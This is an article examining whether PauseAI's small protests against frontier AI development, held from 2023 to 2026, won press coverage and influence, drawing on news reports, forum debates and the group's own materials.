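# PauseAI's claim that small protests about AI risk win press coverage

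## PauseAI's protests of 2023 and 2024 and the coverage they drew

PauseAI is a campaign group that wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems. Its organisers argue that small demonstrations are useful because a few dozen people outside an AI company's office, or even one, can get into the press and show legislators that the public is worried about AI. Skeptics answer that a small crowd mostly shows how few people care.

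Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. PauseAI instead demands that governments agree to an international treaty halting the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that these systems are safe. It wants a treaty because, as Meindertsma told Khatsenkova (2023) in *Could AI lead us to extinction?*, countries compete just as companies do, and a country that paused alone would face strong arguments for resuming.

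PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, names Holly Elmore as its founder and executive director. Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and worked at a think tank before turning to AI in the spring of 2023. She was still working on incorporating the American group when The Inside View interviewed her in early 2024 (*Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*), so most of the protests below took place before it was fully set up.

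Neither organisation seems to have published a formal retrospective on what these protests achieved. The claim about press coverage comes from less formal sources. In its volunteer guide, *Organizing a protest*, PauseAI writes simply that "Journalists like protests" and advises organisers to send reporters a press release 24 to 48 hours ahead, invite them and offer interviews. Elmore made the claim more fully in forum posts and in the interview, where she also admitted she was somewhat puzzled about when it holds.

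### Brussels and London, May 2023

PauseAI's list of its protests begins with a picket at Google DeepMind's London offices from 19 to 22 May 2023 and a demonstration outside OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. The first protest to get an article of its own was in Brussels on 23 May, outside a Microsoft building that was hosting an event on AI. In its announcement, PauseAI (2023) explained its choice of target by pointing out that Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but it addressed its demand to governments, and the EU in particular, asking them to call a summit on the dangers of AI and pause development until the world is prepared.

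Politico ran a story the next day under the headline "The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels" and counted five protesters. Five people had reached an outlet that EU officials read, which is roughly what PauseAI promises in its guide, but the story also made light of how few they were.

On 24 May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke at University College London (UCL) during a world tour. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, reported for Fortune that the queue for the 985-seat hall ran most of the way down a city block, past half a dozen young men with signs. One of them accused Altman through a megaphone of having a Messiah complex. Kahn thought that "a bit far", but he covered the group fairly, describing them chatting thoughtfully with curious attendees and quoting an organiser, the graduate student Alistair Stewart, on jobs,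 misinformation and human extinction. Many other outlets also mentioned the protest.

Stewart told Kahn that his group had no affiliation with PauseAI, although the two shared many goals, and PauseAI lists the UCL protest as "not officially PauseAI". The protest is still good evidence of the press coverage six people with signs can get, but it is weaker evidence of PauseAI's skill in getting it, since the reporters had come for Altman. His tour was a news peg, meaning an event already in the news, such as a summit or a product launch, that gives editors a reason to run a related story.

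Seven more protests followed between early June and mid-August, with four in London and one each in New York, Melbourne and the Netherlands. PauseAI's list of media coverage links no article to any of them. The group did get profiles that summer. Khatsenkova wrote one for Euronews in June, putting the membership at nearly 300. PauseAI lists the piece as coverage of the Brussels protest, but it doesn't mention a demonstration. Its news pegs were a warning from Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that some 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. *SAFETY FIRST* (Meaker, 2023), a Wired profile of Meindertsma, opens with his remark that he cried every other day. In the subheading, Wired called the warnings of groups like his "far-fetched, but not that far-fetched".

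Profiles like these show that journalists found PauseAI interesting, but not that the street protests were the reason. In the months after ChatGPT's release, a new group with a frightened founder was newsworthy in itself.

### San Francisco and the first AI summit, autumn 2023

Elmore's first protest took place outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023. It was specifically against Meta's release of the weights of its language models, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and the right hardware can run the model and remove its safety measures. Elmore (2023) announced the protest ten days ahead in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by evidence and calculation.

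Some readers worried about the press coverage Elmore hoped for. The AI researcher Richard Ngo warned that news media were likely to twist the protesters' words. He objected to calling Meta's existing models "fundamentally unsafe" because he thought the serious danger lay in later ones. He also disliked a line accusing Meta of not being truly open source, which seemed out of place in a protest against openness. Tyler Johnston, who had worked on animal welfare campaigns, replied that the press was keen to criticise tech companies and had no wish to work against activists. Elmore dropped the open-source line as too confusing and kept the rest.

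Elmore told The Inside View that 25 people had turned up, correcting the interviewer's guess of ten. The trade press covered the protest before and after it took place. insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) reproduced the press release in advance, and DailyAI picked out a banner that read "Don't open source doomsday". The most substantial piece came from IEEE Spectrum, a magazine for engineers. Its opening, reproduced with its title in beSpacific's blog post *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*, moves from the protest to a dispute between those who think released weights are dangerous and those who think openness is the only route to trustworthy AI. The headline used the protesters' own phrase, so in that respect at least, Johnston's prediction held up better than Ngo's.

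Elmore told The Inside View that she got far more press interest than she had expected and almost couldn't handle it. She suspected this was because many journalists already had things they wanted to say about Meta, and the demonstration "made it a story".

A larger protest followed three weeks later, on 21 October. Elmore (2023), in *TOMORROW*, billed it as the largest AI safety protest to date, with seven locations in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. The protest was aimed at the AI Safety Summit, the first intergovernmental meeting on the subject, which the British government was to host on 1 and 2 November.

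In the discussion under *TOMORROW*, one participant reported that 30 to 40 people came in San Francisco and guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 passers-by noticed them in two hours. The participant said that about 80 percent of the protesters were acquaintances from the local AI safety, rationalist and effective altruist communities. Elmore has since said that attendance at the San Francisco protests has stayed fairly constant at 25 to 40, and that growth has come from new locations rather than bigger crowds.

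Elmore was pleased at first. She wrote in the same discussion that each San Francisco protest had cost around $2,000 apart from her salary, and that given the good coverage of the Meta protest she would call them "pretty successful already". The participant objected that the volunteers' time was the real expense and brought the total above $10,000. Elmore promised a post-mortem on both protests but seems never to have published one. The closest she came was telling The Inside View a few months later that the October protest had drawn less media attention than the organisers expected. She suggested, without much confidence, that the event was less novel and that a crowd in a park expressing solidarity about a summit in another country lacked the clear conflict of a crowd outside a company's door.

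PauseAI also went to the summit itself. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), a newsletter from an allied group, advertised a protest for 1 November at Bletchley Park, the summit's venue. No turnout figure has been found. The Islington Tribune, a local London newspaper, reported on the protest, but PauseAI lists no article about the day. This counts against any simple theory that protests win coverage when they are tied to a news event, because the summit was about as big as AI policy events got in 2023. Perhaps the reporters there wrote about the ministers and executives instead.

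### OpenAI and the Seoul summit, 2024

Elmore therefore chose a company as her next target. On 12 February 2024 PauseAI protested at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters together with No AGI, a group opposed to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI / No AGI Protest @ OpenAI San Francisco*, which preserves PauseAI's page for the event, describes what prompted the protest. In January OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and a week later Time had reported that the company was taking on the Pentagon as a client.

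The protest got more press than any PauseAI had held before. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* reported "dozens" of protesters, beneath a photograph captioned as not showing this demonstration. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* included both organisers' accounts of what would count as success. Bloomberg covered the protest in a newsletter, and the technology sites ReadWrite and NewsBytes ran stories.

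But PauseAI's message was only part of the coverage. Among the headlines on PauseAI's press page, two led with OpenAI's military work, which was the news at the time, and a third said protesters had "surround[ed]" the office, though there were only a few dozen of them. VentureBeat's coverage featured both Elmore and Sam Kirchner of No AGI, who wanted researchers to pursue the emulation of human brains instead of AGI. According to Longterm Wiki, PauseAI later added a note to its page after security threats, disclaiming any affiliation with No AGI or the group StopAI.

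The last big protest of the period took place on 13 May 2024, about a week before the second AI summit, held in Seoul. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, reported protests in thirteen countries, while DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) counted fourteen cities. Both counts appear to be right, since the United States had protests in New York and San Francisco, and one city in each of the other twelve countries would bring the total to fourteen.

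OpenAI happened to launch a new model, GPT-4o, on the same day, which gave reporters in San Francisco a second reason to cover the protest there. KQED, the local public broadcaster, headlined its report "As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause in Risky 'Frontier' Tech", and the television station ABC7 covered the protest in a story about the launch.

In London, about twenty people protested outside the government department responsible for AI, and two international magazines described them very differently. In Time, Gordon quoted three protesters at length, including a freelance writer who had lost work since ChatGPT appeared, and presented their fears alongside the views of leading AI researchers on both sides. Wired's report began with the protesters rehearsing a chant. They called for safe AI, asked when they wanted it, and hesitated until somebody suggested "Later?" Slashdot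 reprinted this opening.

### Who reported the protests

The table includes reports of the protests but not profiles of the group. A dash means that no report has been found.

| Protest | Turnout | National and international outlets | Local, trade and professional press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Brussels, 23 May 2023 | 5 | Politico | – |
| Altman's talk at UCL, London, 24 May 2023 (not PauseAI's) | about 6 | Fortune (Kahn) | – |
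| Meta, San Francisco, 29 September 2023 | 25 | – | IEEE Spectrum, insideHPC, DailyAI |
| Seven locations in six countries, 21 October 2023 | 30 to 40 in San Francisco | – | – |
| Bletchley Park, 1 November 2023 | unknown | – | Islington Tribune |
| OpenAI, San Francisco, 12 February 2024 | "dozens" | Bloomberg | VentureBeat, The Decoder, ReadWrite, NewsBytes |
| Thirteen countries, 13 May 2024 | about 20 in London | Time (Gordon), Wired | KQED, ABC7, DailyAI |

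Every turnout figure in this section is below 100, roughly the upper limit for a small protest. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the London march of February 2026 at about 300, well above that limit. Among the small protests, size had little visible effect on coverage. Politico covered a protest of five people and Fortune covered one of six, while a protest in seven cities drew almost no coverage.

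News pegs did more to win coverage. Protests tied to Altman's tour, OpenAI's change of policy and the Seoul summit each drew at least one report in a national or international outlet. But the October and Bletchley protests also had pegs, so a clear conflict with a named company, the factor Elmore points to, may explain some of the coverage that a peg alone does not. With seven cases, it is hard to separate the effect of a peg from that of a conflict.

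The table also overstates how often the protests won coverage, because it leaves out most of those that nobody seems to have covered. PauseAI's list has fifteen entries up to February 2024. Five of them have known reports, or six counting Kahn's single sentence about the DeepMind picket. The true number may well be higher, since PauseAI's record of its coverage is incomplete (it omits the IEEE Spectrum article). Still, a volunteer who followed the group's guide in the summer of 2023 should probably have expected no story.

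The five reports in national or international outlets ranged in tone from sympathetic to comic. Time treated the protesters as having reasons for their views. Fortune was wry about the megaphone but presented the argument fairly, and Bloomberg's headline was neutral. Politico and Wired found comedy in how few protesters there were and how unsure they sounded.

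## The case that a few dozen protesters are enough

Put together from PauseAI's guide, Elmore's writings and both organisations' appeals for funds, the argument for small protests goes like this:

1. Journalists like protests, so even one person with a sign can be news.
2. Anyone who sees a protest understands at once that somebody finds the situation unacceptable. That answers an obvious question: if AI is so dangerous, why is nobody in the streets?
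3. Coverage shifts the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without seeming absurd.
4. Officials take note, and the group's lobbyists gain standing because they visibly represent other people.
5. Small protests recruit and train the people who will later run large ones.

The claim about officials depends most on turnout, and it is the one PauseAI has changed most since 2023.

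### Getting into the news

PauseAI tells volunteers in its guide that a protest with a single participant can have a big impact, especially if it gets media attention. Much of the guide's practical advice is about getting that attention. PauseAI advises organisers to choose a place that matches their message, such as a company's headquarters or a ministry, and if possible a date when something relevant is happening there. It asks them to keep swear words off their signs, because the media often won't publish them. It also tells photographers to take close-ups and crop them so that the protest feels "more crowded".

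The cropping tip is in tension with the claim that one participant is enough, because there would be no need to hide a protest's size if viewers didn't care about it. Cropping also works only on PauseAI's own pictures. Reporters can still count the protesters themselves, and Politico's reporter counted five in Brussels.

*One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), a review by the organisation's British chapter, gives another reason why reporters might come despite a small turnout. Many of the chapter's members had never taken part in activism before, and the chapter thinks this makes its protests more interesting to the media. That is plausible, but the review doesn't compare them with protests by seasoned activists. PauseAI also lists "40+ media appearances" among its achievements on an undated roadmap, but this is weak evidence that protests win coverage because the figure doesn't separate reports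 of protests from interviews and profiles.

### What a protest tells onlookers

In autumn 2023, Elmore explained to Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, why she had turned to protest (*Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*). She said that people who see a protest "instantly grasp" that the protesters find something unacceptable, and often understand this better than they would from a blog post weighing pros and cons. She also said that people tend to assume they would protest if they knew of a danger to the whole world. Elmore had assumed much the same, and the AI safety community's reluctance to protest had made her unsure how committed it was.

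She returned to the point in a November 2024 funding appeal for PauseAI US, which described a "missing mood" around AI danger. This is probably the best argument for very small protests in particular. If the public takes a lack of protests as a sign that nobody is really worried, the first twenty protesters matter more than the next twenty.

PauseAI also argues that protesters show they are willing to spend time and energy. This signals sincere concern, because indifferent people would not make the effort. Elmore could already cite an American poll from August 2023 in which 76 percent of adults worried about extinction risks from machine intelligence and 82 percent wanted to go slowly. But answering a poll takes almost no effort. Twenty people who give up an afternoon show that some people hold this worry strongly, though not how many do.

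Miles, who had been at the Meta protest, had doubts about all this. His sign there read "Careful Now", because he couldn't think of much else that was short enough to fit and that he fully believed. He felt it was almost dishonest to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20 percent chance of making things worse. By the end of the conversation he accepted that pausing was better than not pausing, but political systems seemed to him so chaotic that he still couldn't tell whether campaigning for a pause would help or harm.

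Elmore replied that people who hear "Pause AI" conclude more broadly that AI is dangerous and that there is a feasible way to deal with it. Her protest at Meta suggests that they may take away less than that. She had thought its message, that Meta should not share its model weights, was simple, and she was astonished that people were confused. Some found the tone too technical, and someone on Twitter implied that she was racist for supposedly claiming that foreign companies couldn't build equally powerful models. Onlookers may well see instantly that someone objects, but they seem to take longer to understand what the objection is. Elmore concluded that "pause" is a better message because it is harder to misread.

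### From coverage to policy

In a 2023 essay on public advocacy, Elmore distinguished the inside game (seeking change by working within institutions) from the outside game (putting public pressure on them). People worried about AI had mostly played the inside game. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes them as working largely behind the scenes, often as safety researchers at the AI companies or in government. Elmore thought this had made sense while the public dismissed AI risk as science fiction. After ChatGPT changed that, she saw a large opportunity for public pressure that almost nobody was using.

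Elmore took her model from animal welfare. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, can welcome an investment by the meat producer Tyson Foods while the Humane League campaigns against Tyson. The League's campaign gives Tyson more reason to deal with the Institute. Similarly, Elmore expected that a demand to halt AI development would make licensing or monitoring look moderate.

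By November 2024 Elmore was telling donors that most of PauseAI US's benefit would probably come through this effect, whether or not governments agreed to a treaty. One organiser of the October 2023 protest had gone further, telling her that he wasn't sure a pause was a good idea but was more confident that advocating one was. Because the protests can succeed without a pause, the argument is easier to defend but harder to test. Almost any AI regulation passed after a protest could count as a success, and Elmore offered no way to tell which regulations would have passed anyway.

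Her historical examples don't quite show that a few dozen protesters are enough. She cited the abolition of slavery, the temperance movement and the National Woman's Party, which pressed Woodrow Wilson to support votes for women. The party is the closest to PauseAI because its pickets were often small. But Wilson knew it was the militant wing of a much larger suffrage movement.

Another claim is that protests help lobbyists. Elmore told donors that PauseAI US drew its authority in Washington from grassroots support, while other groups relied on prestige or money. A British PauseAI protester has said that politicians sometimes ask lobbyists where the protests are if the issue matters so much, but admitted that this may not be the politicians' real reason for holding back. But Felix De Simone, who lobbies for PauseAI US, reported meeting with 16 congressional offices between August and November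 2024. Many of them had never heard that people might lose control of AI, and he found them more receptive than one might expect. He didn't mention being asked about the size of the protests.

Meindertsma has qualified the argument himself. He wrote in a forum comment that protests were PauseAI's most visible activity but only a small part of its work, and that he thought most of its results had come through "invisible volunteer lobbying". He had spent far more time writing to and meeting politicians and journalists than demonstrating. He still valued protests because they drew attention, brought in volunteers who could then lobby, and gave PauseAI a recognisable name that helped it get meetings.

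Volunteers at PauseAI Australia describe similar experiences in the discussion under da Rui and Fournes's *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026), a fundraising post for PauseAI. One recalled a politician's staffer claiming that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. In Tasmania, an MP offered a volunteer a meeting in response to a single letter. So a very small number of people can sometimes get a politician's attention, as PauseAI argues. But a letter takes less effort than a protest and doesn't expose a low turnout.

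### Recruiting and training

Small protests might still be worthwhile if they lead to bigger ones. PauseAI calls protesting "a social bonding experience" and recommends drinks afterwards to build the community. In her 2024 appeal, Elmore described protests as the core of PauseAI US's in-person volunteer organising and planned one every quarter. She budgeted at most $15,000 a year for events, compared with $260,000 for salaries.

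Growth in Britain gives this some support. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the chapter's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people when its organiser began working for the chapter nearly full-time, and about 300 joined its march in February 2026. In between, it ran a conference in London that trained around 60 volunteers from several countries. But the chapter says that people sign up for a conference or a talk much more readily than for a protest, so it uses such events to recruit people for its protests. Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, co-organised the march and brought about half of the marchers.

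Da Rui and Fournes likewise cite research showing that people mostly join movements through someone they already know. A small protest could help a movement grow this way, since it gives members something to invite their friends to. But the finding is not evidence that many strangers will join after reading about a protest in the news. Friends may also refuse to come. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Elmore complained about effective altruists who wouldn't come to her protests and who then used the low turnout as a reason to dismiss the Pause.

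The evidence on training is more direct. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account of a PauseAI conference, describes a programme of sign-making, lobbying lessons, meetings and a protest. The attendee found it productive and motivating, and local organisers shared tactics that others planned to copy. A small protest takes few resources and lets people learn how to write a press release or talk to a reporter, even if no reporter comes.

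### The precedent of genetically modified crops

In 2023 Charlie Harrison, a researcher on a summer programme run by the Existential Risk Alliance, looked for a historical precedent and chose the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops, another new and profitable technology backed by powerful companies. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on the literature about GM crops, surveyed six expert historians and spent another ten hours researching social movements. He disclosed that he had taken part in several AI protests, and he was among those at UCL when Altman spoke there.

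The campaign succeeded quickly. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Several governments imposed their own bans, the big supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, and from 1999 Europe stopped approving new GM products for about three years. Harrison found that small groups had drawn wide coverage with stunts. Some protesters took over Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. He found no demonstrations of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s. He concluded that changing public opinion and policy doesn't require large protests, and cited the coverage of the UCL protest as a sign that the same could be true for AI.

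Harrison acknowledged that the campaigners had other advantages. Their political allies included Green parties in several national governments, which could restrict GM crops without waiting for the rest of Europe. They also benefited from what he calls trigger events, shocks that made the issue vivid to the public. In March 1996 the mad cow disease scandal broke and GM crops arrived in Europe, and in February 1997 scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. AI protesters had no comparable allies, and he thought this outweighed the reasons for optimism about an American pause in the short term. He also found that the tone of coverage probably mattered more than its quantity, which is a problem for a group that Politico and Wired treated as comic.

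Even with these caveats, the analogy supports less than PauseAI needs. The superheroes at Monsanto were few, but they belonged to a campaign that included Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, consumer groups, farmers and churches. A minister who saw them on the news had good reason to think that many voters agreed. PauseAI had about 300 members in the summer of 2023, and an official who looked into it would have found little more than the people in the photograph. Harrison's history shows that a large movement can do a lot with a small stunt, but it is much weaker evidence that a small movement can. He also picked a single campaign that had succeeded, so his study doesn't show how often small stunts by other groups failed.

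### The 2026 restatement

By mid-2026 PauseAI was making a different argument. Da Rui and Fournes, who is now PauseAI's chief executive, start by imagining a member of the European Parliament (MEP). A policy expert gives her an excellent briefing on AI risk and she more or less believes it, but she does nothing, because acting would use up political capital and none of her voters are writing to her about AI. They think she lacks a constituency, meaning voters who care enough to reward her for acting and to remember it at the next election.

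Da Rui and Fournes give protests a different purpose, describing PauseAI's as "signalling devices for the size and seriousness of the constituency". They rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that politicians take protesters seriously only if they display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment (WUNC). A small protest can do well on all of these except numbers. They also compare a politician considering an unusual position to someone choosing a restaurant for a date. A packed, unremarkable restaurant is safer than an empty one that might be wonderful, because nobody will blame the person who followed the crowd if the evening goes badly. PauseAI wants to show politicians that its position has enough support to be a safe choice. Twenty people on a pavement don't obviously show that, and the new argument has no real counterpart to the guide's line about a single participant.

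Da Rui and Fournes also cite media coverage, but they list outlets without giving a total. They say that the BBC and MIT Technology Review covered the London march of February 2026, and that other publications, including the Wall Street Journal and the Guardian, used images of its placards to illustrate articles about public concern over AI. A count of protest reports would miss this second benefit, since a picture can keep showing readers the demand for a pause long after the march. However, all of this coverage came from the London march, which was not a small protest.

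A critic in the comments on the post questioned whether politicians need a constituency at all, and PauseAI conceded that it would be too strong to say they never act without one. They were discussing the American executive's ban on the AI model Fable. PauseAI answered that one administration can reverse another's overnight decision just as quickly, and that a lasting international treaty would need public backing.

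PauseAI's main evidence that a constituency is needed comes from a conference it held at the European Parliament in February 2026. Eight MEPs attended. In PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, one of them, Ondřej Kolář, warns that something terrible might happen if legislators don't regulate the pace of development. PauseAI combined lobbying and protest for the occasion. It trained organisers over the weekend and, in its *Brussels EP protest 2026*, called a demonstration outside the building for straight after the conference.

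Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green MEP, told PauseAI there that she agreed with its position. Da Rui and Fournes paraphrase what she said next in two different ways, without quoting her. In their summary, they write that an unnamed MEP, evidently Bricmont, "could not act without public support". Later, they name her and write that she "asked for more public support". The first version makes public support a condition of her acting, while the second could be ordinary encouragement to a campaign group.

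Supporters of small protests can cite the episode because a sympathetic legislator said she lacked public support, which PauseAI says its protests are meant to build. Larger protests would not have helped if she had said that the science was unconvincing or the treaty unworkable. Skeptics can also cite it, because PauseAI had held its first widely noticed protest in the same city almost three years earlier, and neither that protest nor the ones that followed had given a politician who already agreed enough support to act on. She was also asking for more people, a request that a protest of the same size with better coverage might not have met.

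## The case that a small turnout shows weakness

Many of the people who object to small protests share PauseAI's worry about AI. They argue that reporters treat a small protest as a curiosity and that it makes the cause look fringe. They also argue that a movement that stays small for long seldom grows, and that growing means taking in allies who blur the message. They made these arguments mainly on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with people who worry about AI, before any PauseAI protest had drawn 100 people in one place. The larger protests of 2026 offer some test of who was right.

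### Coverage that frightens nobody

When an EA Forum user asked why the community didn't protest more, the pseudonymous contributor titotal replied that a movement of only effective altruists would hold "pathetically small protests". These might get "some curious media writeups" but would be unlikely to scare or influence anybody. So titotal accepts PauseAI's claim that small protests win press coverage, but doubts that such coverage changes anything.

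The questioner answered that each extra protester adds roughly the same amount of influence, so joining a small protest does as much good as joining a large one. That may be a good reason for an individual to turn up, but it doesn't answer titotal's point, because if influence is proportional to numbers, 25 people have very little.

PauseAI would have a better answer if it could name a company or government that changed course after a small protest. Its closest example is its 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind. In June it protested outside the company's London office, with about 75 people by one estimate. In August more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter accusing DeepMind of failing to keep its safety commitments, and Time reported that the company had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, the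 institute did get early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI's British chapter points out the timing but offers no evidence that the campaign caused the change. If outside pressure played a part, the politicians and the Time article probably mattered more than the protest.

Coverage of a small protest can also focus on the crowd itself. In March 2026 a new group, Stop the AI Race, marched in San Francisco to ask the heads of AI companies to commit to a pause if their competitors did the same. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred, and joked that the crowd would have fitted into a couple of cars of the local commuter train. It described the marchers as mostly men, "very earnest", and nearly all white. Unlike Politico, which had mocked five protesters in Brussels from outside the movement, Transformer's writer wanted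 the movement to succeed, but still used the march as an example of the movement's insularity.

### A fringe first impression

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, worried that many people would first hear of extinction risk through "those crazy fringe protestors", and that this would sabotage later attempts to persuade them. A protest conveys much less information than a flyer that links to the arguments, so bystanders see a group of strangers opposing something and can't quickly tell that the protesters are thoughtful or have experts on their side. Ruthenis expected this to make bystanders wary, and thought a hostile article comparing PauseAI with vandals or anti-technology terrorists could easily turn that wariness into dislike.

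Elmore replied that this was a strong conclusion with no evidence. Ruthenis admitted that he was relying on intuition and asked whether she had evidence that protests like PauseAI's tend to help their causes. She answered that small protests were the only way to get to big ones and that the baseless claim was that they backfire. When he asked again, she said that no great dataset exists, because historical movements differ in too many ways, but that she was confident in her model of social change. She also thought that he was projecting and that few people outside the rationalist community would see a protest about AI and think of the Unabomber.

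Neither of them had much evidence, but Elmore was running protests, so she arguably had more reason to look for it.

A PauseAI organiser who welcomes new members suggested finding out by wearing a PauseAI T-shirt, handing out flyers in a busy place and tallying reactions. The organiser expected, from experience, that between a quarter and a half of people would be open to the idea of extinction risk, and that most of the rest would not object to it but would pay more attention to unemployment, military uses or deepfakes. Ruthenis said this was the sort of information he had been looking for. The estimate is encouraging for PauseAI, but it doesn't quite test his claim, because people who stop to talk to a friendly volunteer get an explanation, while people who pass a protest or see one on the news may only hear a chant.

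In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and Transformer reported that the man police arrested had apparently posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. This association with violence was close to what Ruthenis had feared, but it came from an online chat that anybody could join, so a group that never demonstrated could have had the same problem.

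### Whether small protests grow into large ones

One commenter in the same discussion challenged Elmore's claim that small protests are the only route to large ones. He had taken part in protests against SOPA, an American copyright bill, and against Stuttgart 21, a railway station project in his German hometown, and did not remember a long run of small protests before either. People had organised quite large ones directly, and these grew for about a month and then shrank. He thought big protests usually follow heavy coverage in the press and on social media. He guessed that a movement that goes many months without substantial growth is unlikely to start growing, and that beginning early isn't worth much.

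Elmore answered that such protests draw on earlier organising even when they seem to come from nowhere. The Women's March, for example, brought together groups with a long history of small demonstrations. Another participant pointed out that southern Germany had already seen decades of environmental protest when the station became an issue. The commenter accepted that large protests have preconditions, but said these mostly don't look like years of small protests on the same subject.

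A third position is that PauseAI needs to exist, with people who know how to organise, when something alarming happens, but doesn't need to grow steadily before then. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, Germany's strong environmental movement helped turn the shock into mass protests, while countries without such a movement saw almost none.

London has the best record for testing these ideas. PauseAI's protest there in May 2024 drew about twenty people. Another in February 2025 was unexpectedly small, which Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, attributed to being too busy to organise it properly. The DeepMind protest followed that June, and then the march past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google on 28 February 2026. The usual figure of 300 for the march is the crowd at its peak. Transformer reported that Pull the Plug put the day's total at 500. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH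 AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), an account by a volunteer for the climate group, describes "thousands" marching, which no other count supports.

In PauseAI's press release about the march (2026), Miller said that every protest the group held was bigger than the last. The dip in February 2025 contradicts that, but the trend was clearly upward. Miller has also estimated that turnout doubles about every seven months. A reader objected that this counts Pull the Plug's half of the 300 marchers, and Miller agreed that nobody should take the exact number seriously. Even if only 150 marchers are counted, turnout has still doubled about every seven months since May 2024, when it was about twenty.

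PauseAI held its next big march in London on 21 November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put turnout at around 1,000, but that report appeared on a small AI news site two weeks later, and the figure may well be PauseAI's own. Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, published in Turkish the day after the march, reported that hundreds of people walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. "Hundreds" is the safer figure, and it could mean anything from no growth since February to a tripling of turnout.

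In San Francisco, by contrast, no protest clearly passed 100 people until November. About two dozen people rallied on 17 September outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026), a report for the local television station KTVU. On 20 October a group called Irreplaceable held a national walkout to demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) put the turnout outside OpenAI at about two dozen again, though activists also rallied in 50 cities and on college campuses. The larger November protest took place when Anthropic's shares began trading. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026) reported that the protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself.

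| Protest in 2026 | Turnout | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others, London, 28 February | about 300 at its peak | BBC, MIT Technology Review, Transformer |
| Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, March | a few dozen to a couple of hundred | Transformer |
| Rally outside Dreamforce, San Francisco, 17 September | about two dozen | Torrez for KTVU |
| Irreplaceable's walkout, 50 cities, 20 October | about two dozen in San Francisco | KQED |
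| Anthropic's stock market debut, San Francisco, November | more than 100 | IBTimes UK |
| PauseAI UK, London, 21 November | hundreds, perhaps 1,000 | Anadolu Agency, Mills |
| Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, London, 5 December | hundreds | Mills |

The crowds at the autumn protests in San Francisco, outside Dreamforce and OpenAI, were no larger than the one at Elmore's first protest three years earlier. Two dozen people still got onto local television and public radio's news site, which gives PauseAI's claim some support.

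### What caused the growth

The commenter's prediction about stagnant movements failed in London, where turnout had stayed below 50 for about two years before rising sharply. His point about media attention held up much better. In September 2026 the news was full of reports of AI agents hacking companies, and an Anthropic researcher warned of a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) used that warning as the news peg for its report on a PauseAI protest outside Downing Street. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days.

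Miller told Foot that the chapter had grown steadily for three years and that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". He credited the researchers' warnings rather than his protests. The government, in effect, did the same. On the day of the Downing Street protest, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said that ministers needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing the technology.

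But the news can't fully explain turnout. Turnout had already risen well beyond its 2024 level at the February march, more than six months before the September surge. And the Dreamforce rally drew only two dozen people, even though it took place in the same week that PauseAI was gaining those supporters in Britain. The day of the week may account for some of the difference, since the Dreamforce rally was on a Thursday morning and both of PauseAI's big London marches were on Saturdays.

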